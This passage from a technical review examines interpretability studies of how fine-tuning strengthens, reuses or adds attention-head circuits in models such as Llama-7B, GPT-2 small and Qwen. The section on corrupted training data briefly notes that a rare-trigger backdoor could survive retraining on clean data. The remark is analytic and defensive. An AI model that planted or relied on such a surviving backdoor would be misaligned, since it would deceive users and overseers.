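| The box label in the question | Box Y | pot |
| The object's position | Box C | bell |

In the last row, the alternate question points to the third object in its own list. If the heads carry only "third", the model should name the third object in the original list, which is the bell.

The method then learns which heads to patch. Every head gets a weight $W_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves its output alone and 0 replaces it completely. Gradient descent minimises

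$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_i (1 - W_i)$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$. The first term rewards producing the target answer, and the second charges a small price for each head patched, so only the useful ones stay in the set. The researchers trained a separate mask for each group and each kind of information on 1,000 examples, then tested the selected heads on new ones.

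In Llama-7B, the masks assigned all 40 heads in Group A to object identity, and 5 of the 7 heads in Group B and 14 of the 20 in Group C to position. Group D responded to none of the three tests. Its name, "Structure Reader", is based only on where its heads attend, and Prakash and colleagues call its function a mystery in their conference slides.

Later work suggests that these labels oversimplify what the heads do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-measured the 40 Value Fetchers on 500 examples. Only 12 of them attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the cases, and one did so in just 2%. For five heads, the output pointed to a wrong object more than half the time. Llama-7B gets about a third of the tasks wrong, so some of these misses may come from incorrect information passed on from earlier in the model,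 but that can hardly explain the 2% result. The mask shows that the group as a whole carries object identities, but some heads in it could still carry the wrong ones.

The same study also has evidence for the grouping. Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change the predictions very little. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits these measurements, the four published groups scored 0.17 and random groupings scored −0.24.

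"Position" is also only an approximate description of what the Position Transmitters carry. When Prakash and colleagues patched them from prompts with random text added at the start, the model named the object at the matching position 35% of the time. This fell to 25% when the alternate prompt began with an extra object and box, and to 16%, close to the 14% expected by chance, when the order of object and box was reversed in the relevant clause. They guess that the model counts object-box pairs from the beginning.

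Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied retrieval of this kind in nine newer models and found that position is only one of three signals the models use. They also look up the partner of the item named in the question, and they use a direct pointer to the answer. In a small Gemma model reading lists of 20 groups, position decided the answer near the ends of the list but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. So even if the four-step account identifies the right route through the model, it probably leaves out some of the information carried along that route.

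### The same heads after training

To test whether the arithmetic-trained models use this circuit or a different one, the researchers ran Llama-7B's 72 heads inside each fine-tuned model, again replacing all other heads with their averages. A circuit's faithfulness is its accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy. They also searched for new circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, found one of 175 heads in each, and tested both in all four models.

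| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's 72 heads | Faithfulness of the 72 | Goat-7B's 175 heads | FLoat-7B's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Random sets of heads had a faithfulness of at most 0.02 in every model, so a faithfulness of 0.88 or more is strong evidence that the old circuit survived fine-tuning. The 72 heads also did better inside Goat-7B and FLoat-7B than the whole of Llama-7B did, which is the best evidence in the study for amplification.

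However, it accounts for less than half of the gain. With the same 72 heads, accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.73 in one model and 0.72 in the other, which is about 40% of the way to 0.82. Some of that increase may be due to the MLPs, since each circuit ran with the MLPs of the model it was placed in. The rest of the gain depends on heads outside the original 72.

Training probably didn't add a hundred new heads to the circuit. Some of the growth from 72 to 175 heads may come from the search, which started from 200 heads in the arithmetic models but only 90 in Llama-7B. Goat-7B's 175 heads also scored 0.77 when tested in Llama-7B, well above Llama-7B's own circuit, so many of the additional heads must have been useful for the task before arithmetic training.

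More surprisingly, this set of heads also outperforms the complete Llama-7B. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the heads outside it make the right answer less likely, so averaging them out helps. If so, arithmetic training may have worked partly by reducing the effect of such heads. With only Goat's 175 heads active, Llama-7B trails Goat-7B by 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the full models. But with FLoat's 175 heads the gap is still 0.13, which makes it hard to put much confidence in this explanation.

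The researchers describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. By their counts, each contains 54 of the 72 original entries in the same group. Most of the missing entries are Value Fetchers. Each circuit lacks 13 of the original 40 in that group. Head 3 in layer 21, which the researchers use to illustrate Group A, is missing from FLoat-7B's circuit. In Goat-7B, five of the base model's Value Fetchers appear among the Position Transmitters instead. These differences could reflect real changes or the somewhat arbitrary cut-offs used in the search.

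Each group's role looks stable. In the new circuits, the masks again linked Group A to identity and Groups B and C to position. Prakash and colleagues also repeated the patching tests in the fine-tuned models, using the heads they had selected in Llama-7B. The position heads scored about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat-7B. The Value Fetchers improved in all the fine-tuned models, by as much as 20% in Goat-7B. A higher score on this test does not guarantee better accuracy on the task, since the Value Fetchers improved even in Vicuna-7B, whose accuracy barely changed.

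The arithmetic models also seem to have more ways of fetching the object. Removing all 40 Value Fetchers from the complete Llama-7B cut its accuracy to 0.19, while removing 68 cut accuracy to 0.41 in Goat-7B and 0.51 in FLoat-7B.

### Patching between the models

In the final experiment, Prakash and colleagues tested which step of the procedure had improved. For each group in Goat-7B's circuit, they took the heads that the masks had linked to the group's main role and patched their outputs from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. For the Structure Readers, whose role they could not establish, they patched the whole group. They then did the same with FLoat-7B.

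Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, so recovery was about 1. Patching the Position Transmitters gave a smaller but substantial gain. The paper reports no comparable improvement from the Position Detectors or the Structure Readers.

The base model, Llama-7B, could use the outputs of Goat-7B's heads without any adaptation. Training could have changed the directions in which heads encode their information, which would have made Goat-7B's outputs unusable by Llama-7B's later layers. The result is therefore good evidence that the two models represent objects and positions in much the same way.

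The two gains overlap because the Value Fetchers' recorded outputs already include any improvement from earlier steps. Patching heads this close to the output therefore cannot show where the improvement began. Full recovery from the last group in the chain is roughly what we would expect if any earlier step had improved. Patching the Position Transmitters is more informative because it shows that part of the improvement is already present one step earlier.

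Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" how the model works. They only speculate that both the added heads and improvements in the shared ones make the new outputs better. The patching experiment could not separate these effects because the patched heads came from the larger circuits, which include both kinds. Of the 56 Goat-7B heads that together closed the gap, at most 27 are also in Llama-7B's Group A, so more than half were not Value Fetchers in the base model's circuit. Patching the shared and added heads separately would have tested the title's claim directly. The paper also describes no patch in the opposite direction, from Llama-7B into Goat-7B.

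### How far the result extends

The study covers one task and three fine-tuned versions of a single 7-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, only work on more tasks and models can establish whether fine-tuning typically preserves a mechanism in this way. Later studies of post-training have tested this, with mixed results.

The circuit does seem to exist in other models. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used path patching on CodeLlama-13B and found four groups of heads that do similar jobs at corresponding tokens. They also added sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and traced how the model retrieves the new object. The steps were similar to those without the added sentences, but most of the heads in Groups C and D were different. The same model can therefore use different heads for much the same procedure, so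 finding that procedure before and after training would not by itself show that the same heads carry it out.

The improvement from arithmetic training is less general than the title of the 2024 study might suggest. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared FLoat-7B and Llama-7B on the older version of the test, which names the box before the object and includes instructions that move objects. When no instruction affected the box in question, FLoat-7B scored 89% and Llama-7B scored 98%. When at least one did, the scores were 5.9% and 4.3%, and neither model beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned with that box. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit in other model families either, but large amounts of extra training on code did. The improvement in Llama-7B was in recalling a fixed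 list in a wording that rules out simple copying, and the account of strengthened and added heads applies to that skill.

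## How does a head become stronger during fine-tuning?

In the box task, cross-model patching could not distinguish the heads that training had strengthened from those it had added. GPT-2 small allows a closer look because it is a smaller model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and has a better-known circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, mapped head by head how the model identifies who receives something in a sentence. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, then fine-tuned the model on that same task and examined what happened to each kind of head.

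### The task and its heads

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject, so the model has to pick the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that are responsible for most of this behaviour. The main kinds are listed below, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

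- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John" and record where the name occurred before. Induction heads do the same job by a different route.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the last token. They attend to the second "John" and write into the queries of the name movers, which steers those heads away from John.
- **Name movers**, three heads including L9H9, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy the name, which raises its logit.
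- **Negative name movers**, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.
- **Backup name movers**, eight heads, copy "Mary" mainly when a researcher has removed the name movers. Because of them, removing all three name movers costs the circuit only 5% of its logit difference.

The logit difference here is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. In the original GPT-2 small it averages 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, so fine-tuning could do almost nothing to improve the model's choice between the two names. It could still raise the probability of the right name, which averaged only 49%, with the rest going mostly to other words.

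### A hundred passes over one task

Chhabra and colleagues generated 6,360 sentences from 15 templates and fine-tuned a model on them for 1 to 100 epochs (passes through the data). They searched for the circuit again at several points. They also ran the original circuit's heads inside the fine-tuned model to see how much of the new performance those heads could produce without the added heads.

| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Original heads alone | Due to added heads | Circuit size |
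|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 1.20 | 1.92% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 2.20 | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 1.48 | 1.98% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 0.37 | 2.25% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 0.41 | 2.68% |

The first four results columns show average logit differences. The paper gives the gap between the new circuit and the original heads as an absolute value. The fourth column is calculated from this gap, assuming that the added heads help.

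Between the first epoch and the hundredth, the logit difference more than quadrupled while the circuit grew by about 40%. Before fine-tuning, the original circuit scored about 3.1. Relative to that baseline, the original heads account for 62% of the circuit's improvement after one epoch, 74% after three and 98% after a hundred. In the box task, they accounted for about 40%. One likely reason is that GPT-2 trained on the task its circuit performs, whereas Llama-7B trained on arithmetic.

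The late figures for the added heads may be too low, since other heads can compensate when the added ones are missing, as the backup name movers do.

The size of the gain is also easy to overinterpret. A logit difference of 6.32 already makes the right name more than 500 times as likely as the wrong one, so the later growth would hardly ever change which of the two names the model chooses. Some of the growth may come from memorised sentences, since Chhabra and colleagues define the score as an average over the fine-tuning data. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they list "overfitting via repeated data" among the conditions they study.

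### Three routes to a stronger circuit

Chhabra and colleagues call the overall change circuit amplification and give three sources for it.

First, fine-tuning can amplify heads already in the circuit. After fine-tuning, the name mover head L9H9 attended much less to "John" and wrote more strongly in the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". The other name movers changed in the same way. The researchers also ablated each group of original heads and found that the fine-tuned model lost far more logit difference than the original model did. But they measured the loss in absolute terms, and after three epochs the fine-tuned model's logit difference before ablation was about three times as large as the original's. Measuring the loss as a share of each model's total would have been a fairer comparison.

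The second source is heads from outside the original circuit that begin to perform one of its existing functions. According to the researchers, none of these heads performs a function new to the circuit.

In the third case, a backup head turns into a regular name mover. L10H10's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three epochs, and its attention came to resemble a name mover's. The workshop version reports that other heads now compensate when L10H10 is missing, as they do for the original name movers.

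This third change is probably more than a side effect of stronger name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that when name movers copy a name, their output makes the backup heads attend to that name less. If nothing else had changed, stronger name movers should have reduced L10H10's contribution further. Instead, it more than quadrupled, so training must have changed either how L10H10 responds to the name movers or the signal it receives from them.

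The table counts the gain from L10H10 towards the original heads because the original circuit includes the eight backup heads, although L10H10 arguably changed roles. The 98% is the share from heads that were already in the circuit, and not all of it comes from heads performing their original role more strongly.

One direct way to test whether fine-tuning only makes a head stronger is to multiply the head's output in the base model and see whether the fine-tuned behaviour appears. Chhabra and colleagues did not try this, but Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran a similar test on the same task during pretraining. Early in its training, Pythia-160M, a small open model, prefers the repeated name and chooses correctly only 32% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin took the head that later does most to correct this and multiplied its early output by up to 16, which raised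 accuracy only to 36%. When they instead gave the early model that head's final weights, accuracy rose to 69%, and the logit difference moved 35% of the way to its final value. In two larger Pythia models, the logit difference moved 68% and 41% of the way. The early head was evidently not just a weaker version of the mature one. Scaling might well work for a name mover that is strengthened by fine-tuning, since that head already does its job in the base model. But without that experiment, growth in a head's contribution doesn't show that the head is merely doing more of the same.

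### Why heads that work against the answer grew too

The negative name movers grew stronger during fine-tuning, even in the longest runs, though one would expect training on right answers to weaken them. Chhabra and colleagues take this as a hint that these heads are important to the task. Wang and colleagues had speculated that such heads help the model hedge, which limits the penalty when it is confidently wrong. But the model hardly ever prefers the wrong name on this training data, so hedging would help very little.

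McDougall and colleagues' work suggests a simpler explanation. They studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does what they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Copy suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

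In the naming task, the name movers make the model predict "Mary". When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from a prompt containing unrelated names, L10H7 and L11H10 almost stopped attending more to "Mary" than to "John", with the difference in attention weight falling to 0.08 and 0.0006 respectively. When the researchers added extra copies of L9H9's output to the negative heads' queries, those heads attended to "Mary" more.

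Stronger name movers should therefore produce stronger negative heads, even if training doesn't change the negative heads' own weights. Chhabra and colleagues ran no experiment to distinguish this effect from a change in the negative heads themselves, but it seems the likelier explanation, and a later result from one of their corrupted datasets fits it well.

### Moving only the attention pattern

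To test whether fine-tuning had improved where the heads attend, Chhabra and colleagues patched only each head's attention pattern from the fine-tuned model into the original. They report that every head in the original circuit performed its function better with the fine-tuned pattern. For a negative name mover, this means suppressing "Mary" more strongly.

The original model supplies everything except the attention pattern, so the improvement must come from where the head attends. This also rules out the explanation that logit attribution increased because fine-tuning scaled up all the model's logits, which would make every head look stronger.

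Better reading probably does not explain the whole increase, however. The name movers already gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, and an attention weight cannot exceed 1. With unchanged value vectors, and ignoring normalisation, even perfect attention would multiply their push towards "Mary" by only about 1.7. Attending less to "John" would also help, but the full model's logit difference more than tripled in three epochs and rose more than sevenfold in a hundred, so much of the increase must come from stronger content or additional heads. The paper does not estimate how much of the gain comes from reading and how much from writing.

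The S-inhibition heads largely determine where name movers such as L9H9 attend, so a better attention pattern in L9H9 does not show that training changed its own query and key weights.

### Damaging the circuit and restoring it

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on three corrupted versions of the data, each designed to interfere with a particular part of the circuit.

| Change to the training sentences | Example ending | Result |
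|---|---|---|
| A random name replaces the right answer | "John gave a drink to Stephanie" | Name movers stop copying "Mary" |
| The subject replaces the right answer | "John gave a drink to John" | Name movers copy "John" |
| A random name replaces the second "John" | "Tim gave a drink to Mary" | No noticeable change |

After three epochs of fine-tuning on random answers, the name movers had completely lost their ability to copy the name, but much of the damage was not visible in the model's output. When the researchers gave the model a prompt whose right answer was "Mary", it still ranked "Mary" first, so a test that only compared "Mary" with "John" would have marked the answer correct. However, its five most likely next words were all women's names with similar logits, from 21.70 for "Mary" to 21.08 for "Stephanie".

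The researchers traced this failure to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered the name movers away from both names instead of just "John". In the workshop version, they traced it one step further back. The induction and previous-token heads still worked as before, but the signal reaching the S-inhibition heads' queries had become too weak to direct them properly. The damage therefore began some way upstream of the heads where it was most obvious.

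Training on the repeated subject reversed the behaviour. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. L9H9 now promoted "John" and suppressed "Mary", while the S-inhibition heads had almost no effect. The negative name movers began to suppress "John" instead of "Mary". Copy suppression predicts this change, since these heads suppress whichever name the rest of the model promotes. Chhabra and colleagues found it surprising because "John" is the correct answer in the new task.

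Cross-model patching of both patterns and outputs indicated that the corruption was mostly in heads of the existing circuit, along with a few new heads. For one of the new heads, L8H11, the two patches had opposite effects. Patching in its new attention pattern made the original model worse at the task, but patching in its new output made the model better. The researchers combine the two results and conclude that the head is harmful overall, because it copies "John". This seems to be a mistake, because the fine-tuned model computes the head's output using the new pattern. The output patch therefore already includes the pattern's effect, and the net effect of that patch on the original model was helpful.

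Retraining on clean sentences restored the circuit. In the reported examples, three epochs of random answers followed by three clean epochs produced a circuit much like the original, as did five epochs of repeated subjects followed by five clean ones. These circuits reproduced 95% and 96% of the full models' performance, respectively, and L9H9 went back to copying "Mary", more strongly than before any fine-tuning. The researchers call this recovery neuroplasticity.

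A few epochs at a low learning rate may have left most of the old weights nearly unchanged, which would make the quick return less surprising. The researchers also suggest retraining on clean data as a defence against poisoned data, but their experiments support this only for poison that gives a wrong answer in every sentence. A backdoor that responds to a rare trigger could survive, since training on clean sentences without the trigger would do little to remove it.

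### Other training data and a second task

The evidence for amplification is weaker when the training data are not about the task. Chhabra and colleagues examined three publicly available versions of GPT-2. Performance, measured by logit difference, rose from 3.56 in the original model to 5.39 after training on instructions and 4.5 after mathematics papers, but fell slightly to 3.46 after Wikipedia articles. A fourth model, which they trained themselves on about 213,000 children's stories, reached 13.51, but they had mixed the naming sentences into its training data.

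The researchers also repeated the main experiments on a task in which GPT-2 must complete "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23. After three epochs of fine-tuning, head L9H1, which attends to the starting year, wrote about twice as strongly as before (36.7 against 17.3 on their measure). The MLP in layer 9 had separated later years from earlier ones by up to 40 logits before fine-tuning, and afterwards it separated some by up to 140. When the researchers trained the model to give earlier years instead, most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit and the MLPs began to favour earlier years. A study that patched only heads would have missed much of this change.

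Both tasks have short, rigid prompts and one-word answers, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. The detailed evidence comes from a few example heads, with no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary. The design also favours amplification, because when a circuit already gives the right answer 99% of the time, strengthening it is the easiest way for training to reduce the loss. Training a model to do something it cannot yet do might require building more of the mechanism from scratch.

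## Does post-training reuse old heads or recruit new ones?

In the box task and the naming task, heads that already performed the relevant function before fine-tuning accounted for a good part of the improvement. Post-training usually targets broader behaviours than giving one-word answers, such as solving competition problems in long written steps or favouring a supplied document over memory. Studies of these behaviours have reached different conclusions about whether the trained model relies on the heads that mattered before or on additional ones.

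Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The studies of the box and naming tasks patched activations between the two models, whereas most of the larger studies of post-training identify the important heads in each model separately and compare the lists. Comparing lists takes less compute, but whether a head makes the list depends on the prompts and the cut-off, and a head on both lists may have nothing to do with the improvement.

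### Early evidence for reuse

Two early studies supported reuse, though neither patched heads between models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a letter, almost always "a", occurs in a string, then fine-tuned the models to count "b". In the fine-tuning strings, "b" usually occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original skill, so they describe the change as a thin "wrapper" around that skill. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, where they used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Some neurons in the model's MLPs write vectors that promote swear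 words. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged but made the neurons less active, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Multiplying the input weights of seven such neurons by ten raised the score to 0.458.

The toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) patched between models, but they patched MLP neurons instead of heads and used average activations instead of separate values for each text. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity across four models. The rest came from small shifts in many other neurons. Patching four groups of neurons whose shifts lowered toxicity produced 85% to 121% of the reduction. The result can exceed 100% because these groups exclude the neurons whose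 shifts raised toxicity, nearly half of the total.

The same could be true of attention heads. The heads that matter most for a behaviour may account for little of the change in it. If so, finding the same important heads before and after training would explain little about how training produced the gain.

### Following the prompt over memory

The most direct recent case for reuse is an audit of how models handle prompts that contradict what they know. Given "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", a model can follow the prompt and answer "Rome", or follow its memory and answer "Paris". In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with a different recipe, and tested how often each followed the prompt. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so the "pre-existing"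 machinery was present before this training but may not have been present right after pretraining.

Five recipes used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Three used SFT and one used DPO. For six of the nine, the researchers also removed each of the model's 336 heads one at a time and listed the eight whose removal did the most damage. They ran this search separately in every model.

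| Training | Share of answers following the prompt | Top eight heads shared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.558 | |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 0.569 | 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stressing evidence | 0.595 | 8 |
| SFT without contradictions | 0.583 | 7 |
| SFT on a mixture of contexts | 0.602 | 7 |
| SFT mostly on contradictions | 0.620 | 7 |
| DPO on contradictions | 0.646 | 7 |

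The shares come from 1,089 facts that the starting model knew and count only answers that chose one side. DPO had a much larger effect on questions like those in its training data, where the share rose from 0.586 to 0.964.

Two random sets of eight heads would share about 0.2 heads on average, so an overlap of seven or eight is far more than chance would produce. The result also held in larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, all four trained versions that the researchers searched had the same top eight heads as the starting model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the DPO version shared seven with its starting model.

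Unrelated tasks often depend on some of the same heads, so the researchers ran the same search on a task that requires recalling facts from memory. None of the top eight heads for recall were among the eight prompt-following heads. Removing the prompt-following heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the contradiction task but by only 0.35 on the recall task. The separation was weaker when the recall heads were removed, which lowered the logit difference by 6.79 on the recall task and by 1.90 on the contradiction task.

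The overlap for GRPO is weak evidence about reuse because GRPO barely changed the behaviour. Across four training runs, the two recipes in the table raised the share by only 0.006 and 0.017 on average. The SFT and DPO results are more informative, but even there the starting model followed the prompt more than half the time, so it must already have had heads that did this.

### A direction found before training

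Gupta and Gupta also looked for something in the starting model that could reproduce the gains. They averaged its residual stream at the last token in layer 21 over the questions where it followed the prompt, then subtracted the average over the questions where it followed its memory. The result was a single direction that they could add to or subtract from any of the models.

Adding the direction to the starting model raised the share of questions on which it followed the prompt from 0.467 to 0.569, an increase of 14 questions out of 137. These rates come from another test set and count every question, including those where the model gave neither answer. The DPO model reached 0.759 on the same questions, so adding the direction produced 35% of DPO's gain without any training. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

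Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect on the trained models. The DPO model's rate was 0.425, compared with 0.701 when a random direction was subtracted instead. For the model trained by SFT mostly on contradictions, the rates were 0.267 and 0.672.

The subtractions show that the trained models need this direction to follow the prompt, but not that the gain from training depends on it. Both rates fell below the starting model's 0.467, so subtraction removed more than training had added, and it might well have lowered the starting model's rate too. Gupta and Gupta list no test of this. The DPO model also gave neither answer on 41% of questions, compared with 27% when the random direction was subtracted. Adding the direction to a model without the training is the better test because it produces part of the trained behaviour.

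The direction also changed little during DPO. By step 160 of 800, the share on questions like the training data had risen from 0.577 to 0.932, close to its final 0.961. At every checkpoint, the measured direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original (1 would mean the directions were identical).

These results are good evidence that training kept using mechanisms the model already had. They don't show how much of DPO's gain those mechanisms explain, since adding the direction still leaves 65% of the gain missing. The researchers did not patch the eight heads from the DPO model into the starting model, which would have measured the heads' share of the improvement. They acknowledge that a stable set of heads and a stable direction cannot rule out new computation elsewhere.

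### New heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for mathematical reasoning. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with several versions that had learned to reason at length. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned through distillation, by training on text written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained the others themselves with SFT or GRPO.

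A refinement of attribution patching scored the connections between components in each model. Each model's circuit consisted of the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, minus any below a threshold. A head counted as "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

The original model's circuit for AIME 2024, a set of American mathematics competition problems, contained 56 heads. Distillation added 32 heads, SFT added 34, and GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training data. During SFT, about half of the new heads appeared in the first 100 steps, and most stayed. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. The GRPO totals probably count heads added at any point in the run, since the circuit at step 2,500 of one run had only one new head.

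This contrast may not be due to the training method alone. SFT used a learning rate of 0.00004, 40 times the rate in the main GRPO run, and larger updates alone could bring more heads into the circuit. The contrast also did not fully hold in another model. In Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO activated many new heads after step 500, and Park and colleagues suggest that this model needed broader changes because it started out weaker at mathematics.

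### Different prompts, different circuits

A more serious problem is that the original and trained models were given different texts. For the original model, Park and colleagues used the beginning of one of its own answers, such as "To determine the molecular", as the clean prompt and the beginning of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", as the corrupted one. For the reasoning model, they swapped the two. Heads that respond to the style of these openings could therefore appear in one circuit and not the other, even if training had not changed them. Cross-model patching avoids this problem because both models receive the same tokens.

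Their own results show that changing the prompt can add many "new" heads to a circuit without any training. They found a circuit for each of Qwen3-8B's two modes, which use the same weights. The circuit for the mode without written reasoning involved many more heads, and it included every head in the reasoning mode's circuit.

### What happened when the new heads were gone

To check whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero and retested the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from circuits for trivia questions. The scores are percentages of problems solved. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

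| Distilled model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent "reasoning heads" | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent "reasoning heads" | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
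| 7B | Original model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the reasoning heads lowered every score, but removing the original model's heads did more damage on GPQA and AMC, so the new heads were not clearly more important than the old ones. The trivia heads mattered most, presumably because the model needs them to produce any sensible text.

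In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3, a difference of four problems out of 30. Removing the original model's heads had the same effect, and removing the trivia heads raised the score almost as much. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the heads that appear after training may confuse the model. But removing three different sets of heads produced nearly the same increase, so chance or some general effect of the ablation seems at least as likely. Either way, this model's results do not support the claim that the new heads are necessary for reasoning.

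Zero ablation, which sets a head's outputs to zero, is also harsher than mean ablation, which replaces them with averages. In a small trial on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean ablation of five reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of five of the original model's heads. The researchers say that mean ablation often separated the groups poorly, and they chose zero ablation to test complete removal.

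Another result in the same study points towards reuse. Zeroing the heads that had emerged during SFT reduced scores on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH from 13.3, 38.5 and 56.0 to almost zero. Those starting scores belong to the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the researchers appear to have zeroed the heads in the model before SFT. If so, that model already depended on the supposedly new heads, and the circuit search had missed them.

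Park and colleagues also changed the strength of heads in the original model, which could in principle test whether training had merely amplified them. They took the heads that emerged during GRPO on a set of school mathematics problems and multiplied their outputs by 1.3 in one test and by 0.5 in another. Both changes lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised the MATH score, to 60.2 and 63.0 respectively. Since strengthening and weakening the heads had similar effects, the tests provide little evidence about whether training made them stronger.

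### Do circuits move during SFT?

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a target task while also training them to keep their performance on a set of science questions. They searched for the target task's circuit repeatedly during training. They report that attention changed far more than the MLPs and conclude that critical components "migrate" during training.

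Their main measure is circuit distance:

$$CD = \sum_{i,j} \left| I'_{ij} - I_{ij} \right|$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is the size of the change in the model's output from disrupting the connection from component $i$ to component $j$ before training, and $I'_{ij}$ is the same quantity after training. A component is a single weight matrix in an attention head or an MLP. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the distance in Mistral-7B was $1.65 \times 10^{-5}$ for attention and $0.84 \times 10^{-5}$ for the MLPs. On a set of factual statements, it was $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ and $0.46 \times 10^{-5}$.

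This measure cannot distinguish migration from amplification. Take an invented circuit with three connections:

| Connection | Effect before training | After pure strengthening | After partial migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Circuit distance | | 3 | 3 |

In the third column, every connection becomes 1.5 times as strong and nothing new joins the circuit. In the fourth column, C takes over most of B's role. The distance is 3 in both cases.

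Chen and colleagues divide the distance by the maximum range of the effects to compare tasks. If they use one constant for each task, as the description suggests, this rescales both distances equally and does not fix the problem. Dividing the effects at each checkpoint by their total would remove any uniform strengthening, as would comparing the ranking of connections before and after training. The researchers compute rank correlations only between circuits from different samples at the same checkpoint.

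The measure can also miss a change. Because $I$ records only the size of an effect, a connection that used to help the right answer and now hurts it by the same amount would add nothing to the distance.

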